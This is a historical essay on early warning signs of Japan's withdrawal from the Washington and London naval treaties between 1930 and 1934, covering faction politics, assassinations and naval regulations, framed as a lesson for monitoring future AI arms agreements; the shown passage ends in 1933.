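# Early signs that an arms agreement will break down: Japan's exit from naval limitation, 1930–34, and the monitoring of AI agreements

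## The naval treaties and what counts as a leading indicator

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and stopped a race in battleship building after the First World War. In 1930 the same five powers signed a second treaty in London, which extended the limits to smaller warships. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. The limits in both treaties lapsed at the end of 1936, and the race resumed.

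Historians usually treat Japan's exit as a step towards the Pacific war. It is also a test of whether outsiders can tell that a state will abandon an arms agreement, and how far in advance. The same question would arise under any agreement between the United States and China to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No binding agreement of that kind was in force in early December 2026, so the evidence has to come from older treaties.

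### What the treaties limited

The Washington treaty (text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) limited navies mainly by tonnage, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without its fuel. It dealt chiefly with capital ships, defined as warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. In practice these were battleships and battlecruisers. Article IV capped each navy's capital ships at 525,000 tons for the United States and for Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The caps held the three largest navies to a ratio of 5:5:3, and this fixing of one navy's size as a share of another's was the ratio system. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) and *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) instead give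 500,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. The ratio is the same, but the treaty's figures are the higher ones.

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, and with a few listed exceptions no power could start building one until November 1931. Each power had to tell the others the dates and dimensions of the large ships it built, but the treaty did not provide for inspections.

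Article XIX froze bases and fortifications on most of the three powers' Pacific islands. The United States could build no new ones in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians, though Hawaii was exempt. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong, and Japan for Formosa, the Kuriles, the Bonins and several other groups. Japan had asked for the freeze. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the navy minister and chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, wanted it to make up for Japan's lower battleship ratio, since an American fleet without forward bases would be weaker when it reached Japanese waters. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), quotes the historian Arthur Tiedemann as saying that the ratio made a Japanese invasion of the eastern Pacific unlikely, while the freeze made American operations in the western Pacific extremely difficult. Japan therefore gained more than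 the 5:5:3 ratio alone suggests, and by leaving it would give up the protection of the freeze, which would end together with the ratio.

The treaty left a large gap because it let a navy build any number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, provided that none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns above 8 inches, and competition moved into those classes. The London treaty of 22 April 1930, reproduced on the reference site NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, closed this gap for the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but did not accept these limits.

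| Class of ship | Treaty | United States (tons) | Britain (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | Washington | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers | Washington | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | London | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | London | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
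| Destroyers | London | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | London | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Across the four London classes, Japan had 367,050 tons against 526,200 for the United States, just under 70 per cent. The treaty also barred the three largest navies from starting new battleships before 1937, except to replace one lost by accident, while France and Italy could still build the replacements that the Washington treaty had allowed them to begin in 1927 and 1929. It removed nine old battleships from the three largest fleets, leaving the United States and Britain with fifteen each and Japan with nine, so the 5:5:3 ratio now also applied to the number of ships.

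The United States was entitled to eighteen heavy cruisers but planned to finish only fifteen, totalling 150,000 tons, by 1935. Under Article 18 it could not complete the sixteenth before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938. Until 1936, then, Japan's 108,400 tons would amount to about 72 per cent of the American tonnage afloat. The share would fall to 60 per cent only in 1938, after the treaty had expired, and only if a successor treaty kept the same numbers. For a Japanese officer who cared about the ratio, it was going to worsen just as the treaty came up for replacement.

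### Article XXIII and the calendar

Under Article XXIII, the Washington treaty would stay in force until at least 31 December 1936. A power that wanted it to end on that day had to give written notice, which diplomats of the period called denunciation, at least two years earlier, by 31 December 1934. If no power did so, the treaty continued, and any power could end it later with two years' notice. One power's notice ended the treaty for all five, and they then had to meet in conference within a year.

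Under these rules, a government that planned to leave the treaty had good reason to wait until the last weeks of 1934 to give notice. Doing so in 1930 or 1932 would have given the other powers extra years to prepare without bringing the exit any closer, since the treaty would still have run to the end of 1936. After the end of 1934, every month of delay would have kept the state bound for a further month. Anyone could have worked out this timing from the text in 1922.

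The London treaty also set deadlines. Its tonnage limits and its ban on new battleships expired on 31 December 1936 whether or not anyone gave notice, and Article 23 committed the parties to meet in 1935 to frame a replacement. A government unhappy with the ratios therefore had to decide by the end of 1934 whether to give notice under the Washington treaty, prepare for a conference in 1935, and plan for the London limits to end a year after that.

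All of this was public. Hansard (1934), the record of British parliamentary debates, shows that on 3 May 1934 a member of the House of Commons asked whether Britain itself would give notice before 31 December. Anthony Eden replied that the government had no present intention of doing so. Observers could tell from the deadline when trouble was likely to come, but all five powers had the same right to leave, so the date did not show which of them would use it, or whether any would. A political or military signal is worth watching only if it helps predict whether a power will leave, and which one.

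Japan remained bound by treaty limits until the end of 1936, though popular accounts sometimes say it was free to build whatever it liked from 1934. On the day Japan's notice ending the Washington treaty arrived, Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, said in his *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934) that the treaty's provisions would remain in force until the end of 1936. The entry in the British register of treaties, UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, records that Japan denounced the treaty on 29 December 1934, with effect from 31 December 1936. The London limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines bound Japan for the same two years. Somogyi and Blanton describe the 1934 notice as a refusal to renew the London treaty, but it concerned the Washington treaty; the London limits would lapse without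 any notice. They do correctly date the first Japanese fleet carriers designed without regard to treaty limits, *Shōkaku* and *Zuikaku*, which Japan laid down in 1937 and 1938.

Japan left by a route that the treaty provided, and Hull conceded that any nation had the right not to renew. The event to predict is therefore Japan's lawful notice, given two years before the limits ended, rather than a violation. Warship building before 1937 also needs careful interpretation, because the treaties allowed much of it.

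### The Navy Ministry, the Naval General Staff and the two factions

Two bodies ran the Japanese navy. The Navy Ministry, a department of the cabinet, controlled the budget, personnel and treaty policy. The Naval General Staff planned operations and answered to the emperor, not to the cabinet. By 1930 the dispute over naval limitation was roughly between these two bodies. The National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions favoring / opposing the conclusion* of the London treaty shows the navy minister, Takarabe Takeshi, and his vice minister, Yamanashi Katsunoshin, in favour, and the chief and vice-chief of the Naval General Staff, Katō Kanji and Suetsugu Nobumasa, against. Historians call the first group the treaty faction and the second the fleet faction, though both were loose groupings.

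The treaty faction accepted the ratio mainly because it feared an unrestricted arms race. Katō Tomosaburō (a different man from Katō Kanji) had told colleagues that Japan was far weaker than the United States and Britain and would gain by keeping them tied to a fixed proportion. During the Washington conference he asked the navy's senior officers in Tokyo whether he could go below the 70 per cent that they considered essential. Costlow quotes their answer that if the conference failed, a fiercer race would follow, and Japan could not match American numbers, so they gave way. The fleet faction never accepted that bargain and wanted freedom to build. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, traces its opposition through the 1920s and finds it strongest among officers of the Naval General Staff.

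### Signals, lead times and false alarms

A leading indicator is an observable event or measure that tends to occur or change before the outcome it is used to predict. Economists use the term for figures such as new building permits, which tend to fall before a recession. The lead time is the interval between when a signal can first be seen and the event it is used to predict. The public fight over the London treaty was over by October 1930, when Japan ratified it, so its lead time as a signal of the 1934 notice was more than four years. A false alarm is a signal that appears even though the agreement survives.

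A signal's value depends on how often it gives false alarms, which people tend to leave out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 100 years of treaty life, 10 years come just before a breakdown and 90 do not. A signal appears in 8 of the 10 and in 27 of the 90. Only 8 of the 35 years with the signal precede a breakdown, so when it appears, the chance that the treaty is about to fail is about 23 per cent. That is more than double the 10 per cent average across all years, but still too low to predict a breakdown.

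Signals also differ in how they relate to the outcome:

- Some help to cause it. If a government dismisses the officers who would have argued against leaving, leaving becomes easier.
- Some only accompany it. Angry speeches and a decision to leave may both come from a third source, such as an economic slump or a war elsewhere, and silencing the speakers would not save the treaty.
- Some follow a decision already taken. In late 1934 Japan invited the other powers to give notice jointly with it, and they declined, as Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, explained when he handed over the Japanese notice. The invitation was an excellent sign of what was coming, but by then the government had made up its mind.

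A signal that only accompanies an agreement's breakdown can predict it as well as one that causes it. Someone who hopes to rescue the agreement needs to know which kind of signal they are seeing, and needs to see it before the decision to leave, but the most reliable signals tend to come late.

Five kinds of signal appear in the Japanese case: violence against the treaty's supporters, the removal of moderates from important posts, changes in military doctrine (the official view of which war to prepare for and how to fight it), changes in officials' public language, and warship building.

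At least three of the five had already appeared in the 1920s, while the treaty held. On doctrine, Costlow, drawing on Asada, notes that Japan's official defence policy began to treat war with America as inevitable at about the time the Washington treaty made such a war hardest to fight. On language, witnesses saw Katō Kanji in tears on the day Japan accepted the 60 per cent ratio, shouting, "As far as I am concerned, war with America starts now." On building, the Japanese navy built heavy cruisers that were faster and better armed than their American counterparts, to substitute for the battleships it could not have. An observer who took these as signs of an early exit would have been wrong for more than a decade, during which Japan signed a second treaty in 1930.

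Whether they were false alarms or very early warnings depends on the time limit, which the definitions don't set. Most arms treaties end sooner or later, so without a limit almost any hostile act would count as a correct prediction. A claim that a signal predicts breakdown therefore means little unless it specifies a period. The doctrine of inevitable war, for example, counts as a false alarm if the limit is five years but as a correct prediction if it is fifteen.

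Hindsight makes this harder, because a reader who knows that Japan left in 1934 will notice whatever points that way in the preceding years and overlook the rest. Later events also changed how people judged the Washington conference. Ernest May, in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), recalls that commentators in the 1920s cited it as proof of what bold offers could achieve. Once warship building resumed in the 1930s, they cited it as an example of wishful thinking, and in the early Cold War sceptics used it to argue for strict enforcement of any nuclear agreement.

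A partial remedy is to date each signal by when an outsider could first have seen it, and to check what people predicted before they knew the result. This rules out much of the best evidence. Asada reconstructed the quarrel inside the Japanese navy from naval records that no historian had used before, and much of what he describes was hidden at the time. An American or British diplomat in Tokyo had only newspapers, official appointments, the shipyards and whatever Japanese officers chose to tell him.

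## 1930–1932: The fight over the London treaty and the attacks on its defenders

In 1930 a foreign diplomat in Tokyo could learn a good deal about the fight over the London treaty from the newspapers, because senior naval officers fought the cabinet more or less openly from March to October. Between November 1930 and May 1932 gunmen shot two prime ministers, a former finance minister and the head of the Mitsui business group, and all four died. It is only partly true that the treaty's opponents lost the argument and turned to murder. Two of the four killings had little to do with the navy, and one of the murdered prime ministers had led the party that attacked the treaty.

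### Why 70 per cent

The Japanese navy wanted 70 per cent of American strength long before anyone proposed a treaty. Nish, in *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor*, a review of Asada's book of that name, dates the figure to Japan's defence plan of 1907, which also made the United States the navy's hypothetical enemy. Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer gives the reasoning. The American fleet would have to cross the Pacific in a war, and Japanese planners assumed that an attacker needed to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be 67 per cent stronger than a Japanese fleet at 60 per cent of its size, but only 43 per cent stronger than one at 70 per cent. Its advantage would be exactly 50 per cent if the Japanese fleet were two-thirds of its size, so 70 per cent was the nearest round number that kept the advantage below what an attacker needed.

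American planning seemed to confirm the Japanese calculation. In October 1920 Tokyo obtained a copy of a confidential American war plan, and from this and other intelligence the Naval General Staff gathered that the US Navy wanted a three-to-two advantage before it sailed west. Katō Kanji thought the whole dispute arose because both navies had made the same calculation, which led the Americans to insist on 60 per cent for Japan and the Japanese to insist on 70. If he was right, no ratio could have satisfied both, because any figure that made Japan feel safe would have left American officers doubting that they could reach the Philippines. At the failed Geneva conference of 1927, Rear Admiral Hilary Jones told the Japanese that even 50 per cent would give them practical parity in their own waters, and that 60 was already generous.

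A simple model shows why ten percentage points could matter so much. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published it in 1914, so the Japanese figure did not come from him. Suppose two fleets of identical ships, A and B in number, all within range of each other. Each fleet loses ships at a rate proportional to the number of enemy ships still firing:

dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

A² − B² therefore stays constant throughout the battle, so fighting power grows as the square of the number of ships. A ratio of 10 to 6 in ships becomes 100 to 36 in power.

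| Japanese ships for every 10 American | American superiority in ships | Fighting power, US to Japan | American superiority in power | American ships left after sinking all the Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.67 to 1 | 100 to 36 | 2.78 to 1 | 8.0 |
| 6.67 (the planners' break-even) | 1.50 to 1 | 100 to 44 | 2.25 to 1 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 1.43 to 1 | 100 to 49 | 2.04 to 1 | 7.1 |

Raising the Japanese fleet from 60 to 70 per cent of the American fleet makes it a sixth larger but increases its fighting power by more than a third. Japan still loses at 70 per cent, though it sinks about three in ten American ships instead of two in ten. This model has no threshold at 70 per cent, and the ratio only made sense as part of a plan to sink American ships before the main battle.

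Suetsugu Nobumasa worked out such a plan for the navy in 1923–25, when he commanded a submarine squadron. Large, fast submarines would attack the American battle fleet throughout its crossing of the Pacific, and by the late 1920s the Naval General Staff had given heavy cruisers the same task. If these attacks sank three in every ten American battleships, a Japanese fleet at 70 per cent would face a fleet of equal size. At 60 per cent it would still face odds of 49 to 36. The case for the ratio thus depended on submarines and heavy cruisers, both of which the London conference met to limit.

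Some Japanese admirals did not accept the argument. Officers of the treaty faction thought that even 70 per cent would not win a war against American industry. In a commentary printed in Webster's *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930*, the historian Peter Mauch quotes Admiral Suzuki Kantarō: "Only the mediocre could clamour for 70 percent or nothing." Katō Kanji argued instead that because the United States could turn its factories to building warships once a war began, Japan needed a large fleet in peacetime and a decisive battle early on. Nobody could settle the dispute by calculation, because it depended on whether the navy existed to deter the United States or to fight it.

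### What Japan asked for and what it got

Hamaguchi Osachi, prime minister since July 1929, wanted lower public spending and good relations with Britain and the United States, and a naval agreement would help with both. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, his cabinet decided on 26 November 1929 to demand 70 per cent of the total American tonnage in auxiliary ships (cruisers, destroyers and submarines), 70 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines, the strength Japan's existing building programme would produce. The table converts the two percentages to tons, using the American limits in the final treaty.

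| Demand | Tons demanded | Tons in the treaty | Result | Shortfall (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of American auxiliary tonnage | 368,340 | 367,050 | 69.8% of the American figure | 1,290 |
| 70% of American heavy cruiser tonnage | 126,000 | 108,400 | 60.2% of the American figure | 17,600 |
| 78,000 tons of submarines | 78,000 | 52,700 | 67.6% of the demand | 25,300 |

The overall shortfall was less than the tonnage of one destroyer of the largest size allowed, which EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives as 1,850 tons. Japan fell short by almost two ships in heavy cruisers. The submarine cut equaled twelve boats of 2,000 tons each, the size limit for nearly all submarines in the treaty text on NavWeaps.

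Wakatsuki Reijirō, the former prime minister who led the delegation, believed that he had obtained all three demands in substance. The overall ratio was almost exactly what Japan had asked for, the delay in American building would keep Japan above 70 per cent in heavy cruisers until 1936, and the United States had accepted equality in submarines. His naval advisers ranked the demands in the opposite order. Vice Admiral Sakonji Seizō, the chief adviser and a supporter of limitation, called the overall ratio a mere token and considered it the least important of the three. Equality in submarines did little to reassure them, because Japan's submarines were meant to sink battleships, not to fight American submarines, and Japan needed enough of them for that task however many the Americans had. Katō Kanji, who called the offer the crust of a pie without the filling, told Hamaguchi on 19 March 1930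 that the cut in submarines would hamper the capture of the Philippines and patrols near Hawaii.

The complaint was reasonable on the navy's own assumptions, because Japan kept its overall percentage by taking more light cruisers and destroyers while giving up some of the ships its plan to wear down the American fleet depended on. But the critics left out what the United States could have done without a treaty. Japan could have built the 78,000 tons of submarines it wanted, but the United States could have built as many heavy cruisers as Congress would pay for.

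The British government followed some of this because its codebreakers could read most Japanese diplomatic traffic. In one telegram that Webster reproduces, dated 8 February 1930, Hori Teikichi complained that the Americans' disregard for Japan's demands must count as an insult, and recommended steering the talks towards deadlock if they would not give way. Hori was head of the Naval Affairs Bureau and one of the navy's firmest supporters of limitation. Mauch infers that the treaty faction needed concessions from abroad to overcome its opponents at home. Even with access to secret telegrams, an outsider could easily have put Hori in the wrong faction. The codebreakers did not finish this telegram until 14 March, a day after the negotiators had reached a compromise.

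### The ratification crisis

Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo and the American senator David Reed agreed on the terms on 13 March, and the next day all the Japanese delegates asked Tokyo to accept them. Takarabe Takeshi, the navy minister and a delegate, signed that telegram, but on 26 March he changed his mind and urged the government to hold out even if the conference collapsed. The day before, according to Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, Hamaguchi had told the vice navy minister, Yamanashi Katsunoshin, that he would not let the conference fail, "though I lose my life itself". On 27 March the emperor told Hamaguchi to conclude the treaty quickly, and on 1 April the cabinet cabled its acceptance. In London, junior naval officers plotted to storm Takarabe's hotel suite, and one of the Japanese civilians got a bloody nose.

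Katō Kanji, chief of the Naval General Staff, then tried to block the treaty by presenting the emperor with a report against it. The National Diet Library notes that people thought he had at one point accepted the compromise, so his protest looked like a reversal. The protest led to the charge that the cabinet had infringed the right of supreme command.

The charge rested on two articles of the 1889 constitution. Article 11 gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy, and Article 12 gave him the power to fix their organisation and peacetime strength. By established practice, the general staffs, not the cabinet, advised him on operations under Article 11, but nobody had settled who advised him on the size of the fleet. The Naval General Staff argued that the cabinet could not decide the fleet's size over the objection of the staff's chief. According to Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament*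 (1994), the government replied that the treaty raised political and economic questions, which were the cabinet's business.

If the staff was right, no cabinet could sign an arms agreement that the navy's operational planners disliked. The army had its own reason to support the staff's claim: Hamaguchi had run the Navy Ministry himself while Takarabe was in London, and senior army officers feared that a civilian might next take charge of their ministry. Fanning thinks that if the cabinet had simply put the treaty before the emperor, the war minister would almost certainly have resigned and brought the government down. Hamaguchi avoided this by never asserting that the cabinet alone had the right to approve the treaty.

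The opposition party, the Seiyūkai, led by Inukai Tsuyoshi, had lost the general election of February 1930 heavily to Hamaguchi's party, the Minseitō, and it used the treaty to attack a government with a large majority. Accounts differ on how far it went. The National Diet Library lists the Seiyūkai with the General Staff and the civilian right among those who attacked the government over supreme command. Fanning writes that the party attacked the treaty but stopped short of endorsing the staff's constitutional argument, which officers could one day turn against a Seiyūkai cabinet. In both accounts, a party that wanted office gave the officers' complaint a hearing in the Diet, Japan's parliament, that the officers could not have obtained themselves.

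Outsiders could see much of this. Katō believed that Japan had lost at Washington in 1922 for lack of public support, so this time he made sure there was a public campaign. Naval officers spoke in public halls and schools about the 70 per cent demand, and the newspaper *Tokyo Nichi Nichi* compared the compromise to a beautiful lacquer lunch box full of gruel. Katō refused the America-Japan Society's invitation to a farewell dinner for the American ambassador, according to TIME, and when Takarabe paid him a courtesy call after returning from London, the visit lasted the five minutes that etiquette required. A junior officer presented Takarabe with a dagger and called him a traitor.

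The most informative event of that summer, though a less public one, came on 23 July, when the Supreme Military Council, a body of senior officers, gave the emperor its formal reply on the treaty. The council would accept the limits until they expired in 1936 but opposed any extension. The emperor had foreseen this and tried to get an assurance that the navy's view would not bind Japan at the conference due in 1935. Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer also quotes a letter to Katō in which Suetsugu argued that the only course left was to force the treaty's abrogation. So the navy had a settled position against renewal more than four years before Japan gave notice. But it gave that position as advice to the throne, and a foreign diplomat would have had to guess at it from the speeches and the snubs.

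On 24 July, Hamaguchi sent the treaty to the Privy Council, a body of senior statesmen who advised the emperor on treaties. Its examining committee argued for weeks. The cabinet had the support of most large newspapers and of Saionji Kinmochi, the last survivor of the elder statesmen who chose prime ministers. The committee gave way late in September. The Auckland Star's *Ratification* (1930) carried a cable from Tokyo that described "the bitterest conflict" between cabinet and naval leaders, and jubilation now that it was over. The Taranaki Daily News' *London Naval Treaty* (1930) reported that the full council passed the treaty in the emperor's presence on 1 October. Japan ratified it the next day.

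By then both sides had lost their leaders because of the struggle. Katō and Suetsugu had left the Naval General Staff, and Yamanashi and Takarabe had left the ministry. The treaty had survived a revolt by the head of the naval staff, a constitutional challenge and an opportunistic opposition.

Naval officers in the United States and Britain also opposed the treaty. Rear Admiral Frank Schofield estimated, according to Fanning, that 70 to 80 per cent of American naval officers disagreed with Admiral William Pratt, the delegation's pro-treaty adviser. Members of the General Board, the navy's senior advisory body, testified against Pratt, but the Senate approved the treaty by 58 votes to 9. In Britain, two former heads of the Royal Navy, Beatty and Jellicoe, backed a move in the House of Lords to delay the treaty, and Winston Churchill led the attack on it in the Commons. Admirals protested in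 all three countries that year, but only Japan later gave notice of withdrawal, so treating naval opposition as a sign of exit would have been wrong in two cases out of three.

Japan was different because its officers had more power to act on their objections. An American admiral who lost the argument could write to a senator, while a Japanese chief of staff could go over the cabinet's head to the emperor, and a service minister could bring down the government by resigning. An observer could learn more from these powers, which rested on publicly known ordinances and custom, than from the protest itself.

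### Four killings

On 27 October 1930 the three governments deposited their ratifications, and Hamaguchi joined the British prime minister and the American president, Herbert Hoover, in a radio broadcast. Hoover spoke of "a great event in the progress of peace" in his *Remarks on the Deposit of the Instruments of Ratification of the Treaty* (1930). Eighteen days later a gunman shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo railway station.

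| Date | Victim | Attackers | Main stated motive | Victim's part in the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 1930 (died August 1931) | Hamaguchi Osachi, prime minister | Sagoya, a civilian nationalist | Infringement of the right of supreme command; hard times | Its chief defender |
| 9 February 1932 | Inoue Junnosuke, former finance minister | A follower of the preacher Inoue Nisshō | Rural poverty and the government's economic policy | Hamaguchi's cabinet colleague, in favour of naval savings |
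| 5 March 1932 | Dan Takuma, head of Mitsui | Another follower of Inoue Nisshō | Big business and its currency speculation | None |
| 15 May 1932 | Inukai Tsuyoshi, prime minister | Young naval officers and army cadets | Direct rule by the emperor; the naval ratio | Led the party that attacked it |

Hamaguchi was shot in November 1930 and died the following August, though Fanning dates the assassination to early 1931. By the usual account, Sagoya, the gunman, told the police that Hamaguchi had infringed the right of supreme command, but could not explain what that meant. If so, a technical argument from the Naval General Staff had reached him as a slogan within about seven months.

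By early 1932 Japan's exports and farm incomes had collapsed in the Depression. The army had begun seizing Manchuria in September 1931, against the cabinet's wishes. As finance minister, Inoue Junnosuke had returned Japan to the gold standard in January 1930, at a rate that pushed prices down just as the world slump arrived. Many people believed that Mitsui had made a fortune by buying dollars before Japan left gold again in December 1931. Inoue Nisshō, who was not related to the finance minister, taught a small band of followers that each of them should kill one member of the ruling class. The killers spoke of ruined villages and greedy financiers, and their grievances had little to do with naval tonnage. But Inoue Nisshō's circle overlapped with a group of young naval officers who planned the attack on Inukai.

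According to HistoryNet, five of the plotters met in a restaurant on Friday 13 May 1932: two naval officers, an army cadet, and a student and a teacher from a rural school that taught love of the native soil. They meant to terrorise the civilian government until the country came under martial law and the army could rule in the emperor's name. That Sunday afternoon, nine young officers and cadets visited the Yasukuni shrine, then went to the prime minister's residence and shot Inukai. The plan for martial law failed, but no party politician headed a government again until after the Second World War.

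### The trials

The navy and the army each waited more than a year to try their own men. An army court-martial of eleven cadets began on 25 July 1933, according to TIME, and gave each of them four years. The naval trial ran through the same summer and into the autumn, which gave the accused months to explain themselves to a sympathetic press. TIME's *Japan*, a November 1933 report on the verdict, gives their two main claims. They said they had acted to bring the emperor into more direct control of the government, and that they were protesting against the "shameful naval ratio" of 5:5:3, which they thought should have been 5:5:5.

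According to Tokyo Weekender, the court received more than 110,000 petitions for clemency. The conspirators' sentences ranged from one year to fifteen, and the six men whom TIME treats as Inukai's killers got between ten and fifteen. A few days earlier, Japan's supreme court had upheld a death sentence for Sagoya, whose victim had lived for nine months after the attack. An amnesty later spared Sagoya. A senior naval figure told the Japanese news agency Rengo that sentencing even one naval defendant to death would have caused unrest among the navy's officers.

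The contrast was a better signal than the killing. Any country can produce a handful of assassins, but a service rarely lets its own men use their trial to attack an arms treaty for months and then spares them because their comrades might object. The American naval attaché recognized this from the public hearings while they were still going on. In an August 1933 report that Fanning quotes, sixteen months before Japan gave notice, he wrote that the publicity was "clearly directed toward preventing" Japan from ever again accepting a treaty without practical parity.

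### How much the treaty had to do with it

Sagoya and the naval officers named the treaties among their reasons, but Inoue Nisshō's followers acted mainly on economic grievances. An analyst who counted all political murders in Japan would have recorded four in eighteen months and concluded that the danger to naval limitation was rising steeply. If the analyst had counted only murders in which the attackers named the treaties, the total would have been two, eighteen months apart.

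The naval officers' testimony in 1933 is weak evidence of why they acted in May 1932. The plot's stated aim was martial law, and the plotters included a teacher worried about farmers. In 1930 the navy had demanded a 70 per cent ratio, not equality. Katō Kanji had long argued that a sovereign state had a right to equality, but 5:5:5 became the navy's general demand only around the time of the trial. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the Japanese navy's publicity, finds that the navy lost control of public debate after the London conference and the seizure of Manchuria, and began to put its own case directly in mid-1933. The defendants may have been giving their audience the argument that was current in 1933.

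Opposition to the treaty also does not explain well why they killed Inukai. In 1930 he had done as much as any politician to embarrass the treaty's defenders. By 1932 he was prime minister, had resisted recognising the puppet state that the army was setting up in Manchuria, and supported party government. His killing also put a friend of the treaty in office. The National Diet Library's *5.15 Incident of 1932* shows his successor, Saitō Makoto, at his first cabinet meeting. Saitō was a retired admiral who had backed the treaty in 1930, and extremists held it against him for years. According to an American embassy report published by the Office of the Historian, the defence at an army court-martial in 1936 still accused him of helping to bring about Japan's acceptance of the treaty. Anyone who scored the killing by its immediate effect on who governed would have counted it in the treaty's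 favour.

Hamaguchi was shot a little over four years before Japan's 1934 notice, and Inukai two years and seven months before it. Both attacks therefore count as false alarms if a warning must come true within two years, but as correct predictions if the limit is five. Nothing in the attacks pointed to 1934 rather than 1931 or 1938, and an observer could have learned from them at most roughly which country to worry about.

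### Whether fear changed what moderates did

Violence might have done more than accompany the treaty's decline. If it frightened the treaty's supporters into silence, it helped to cause the exit.

The clearest case is Wakatsuki, who had negotiated the treaty. He defended it in a speech in October 1933 but stopped soon afterwards. Fanning says he stopped because he realised he was probably marked for assassination and because public opinion seemed to favour the navy. Either reason would have been enough, so his silence alone doesn't show whether he was afraid. Other signs of fear date from the same months. TIME found that no prominent Japanese would let it quote him by name on the sentences. It also reported that a student went to Takarabe's house with a dagger, read out a protest against the London treaty and cut open his own abdomen in front of the admiral's secretary. American diplomats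 reported further plots in 1934.

However, the people who carried the treaty through in 1930 knew the danger and went ahead. Before the cabinet voted, Hamaguchi spoke of losing his life. The head of the Tokyo police told Yamanashi afterwards that he was lucky to be alive. Saitō accepted the premiership within days of his predecessor's murder. Fear had not silenced Wakatsuki by October 1933, when he made his speech after three years of killings. In late 1933, while the verdicts outraged politicians, the two main parties were also trying to combine against the military.

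Moderates had also begun to back away before the shooting of Hamaguchi. When Wakatsuki came home in June 1930, TIME quoted him as telling reporters, "I had nothing to do with the Japanese Government's decision to sign the Treaty". This was an odd thing for the chief delegate to say. It may have been constitutional tact, or ordinary political caution during a row over who had the authority to decide. Hamaguchi was attacked five months later, so the attack can't have prompted the remark.

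Besides spreading fear, the shooting of Hamaguchi kept the treaty's strongest advocate out of the Diet when he needed to defend it there. Shidehara Kijūrō, the foreign minister, stood in for him, and early in 1931 told the Diet that the treaty must be satisfactory since the emperor had ratified it. The opposition accused him of hiding behind the emperor. A photograph in Aflo's *Tokyo, Japan* shows Shidehara with his head bowed, apologising and withdrawing the remark. A healthy Hamaguchi with a large majority might well have withstood this pressure from members of parliament.

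Inside the navy, the treaty's opponents did not need to frighten anyone, because officers who favoured limitation would lose their posts through ordinary personnel orders and the July 1930 advice against renewal was already the navy's formal position. Fear seems to have left the treaty with fewer public defenders by the end of 1933, when a cabinet that wanted to renew it would have needed them. The evidence that fear changed any minister's vote is much weaker, and mostly concerns men who had left office by the time they fell silent.

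## 1932–1934: Treaty supporters lose control of the navy

In early 1932 Prince Fushimi Hiroyasu, an admiral and member of the imperial family, became chief of the Naval General Staff. He replaced Taniguchi Naomi, who had taken over in 1930 when Katō Kanji left the post after revolting against the London treaty. In February Takahashi Sankichi, one of Katō's closest followers, became vice chief. The army had put a prince at the head of its own general staff in December 1931, so a foreign observer could reasonably have thought that the navy appointed Fushimi only to match the army.

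Fushimi's rank mattered because the Navy Ministry had until then been stronger than the Staff. Ōta's (太田) 2010 study of the navy's personnel changes, *「大角人事」再考*, compares the careers of the men who held the top posts between 1912 and 1936. Before taking office, the eight navy ministers had spent an average of almost six and a half years in Ministry posts and just over two years in the Staff. The seven chiefs of the Staff had averaged about two and a half years in the Ministry and more than four and a half in the Staff. The minister controlled appointments in both bodies, so he could move or retire a Staff officer who opposed him, but he could hardly do that to Fushimi, who was a prince.

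### The 1933 regulations

The regulations in force during the 1930 constitutional quarrel dated from 1893 and did not say who decided the size of the fleet. Two new texts replaced them in autumn 1933. *井上成美*, an archive note from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, dates the ordinance on the Staff to 26 September and the rules for business between the Staff and the Ministry to 1 October.

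The business rules mattered more. They let the Staff draft proposals on the size of the fleet, negotiate them with the minister, and propose sending ships abroad in peacetime. Previously, if Japanese residents overseas needed protection, the minister asked for the force and obtained the cabinet's approval before the Staff began planning under his direction. The minister kept the budget, his seat in the cabinet and, on paper, all appointments. But a prime minister who wanted to repeat in 1935 what Hamaguchi had done in 1930 would have had to start from a figure the Staff had drawn up.

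Terashima Ken, head of the Ministry's Naval Affairs Bureau, and Inoue Shigeyoshi, who ran its first section, resisted to the end. Fushimi grew impatient and suggested replacing Inoue to speed things up. On 15 September the navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, moved Terashima to the command of the training squadron, and the ordinance followed eleven days later. On 3 October, two days after the business rules took effect, Terashima lost that command too, officially because of illness.

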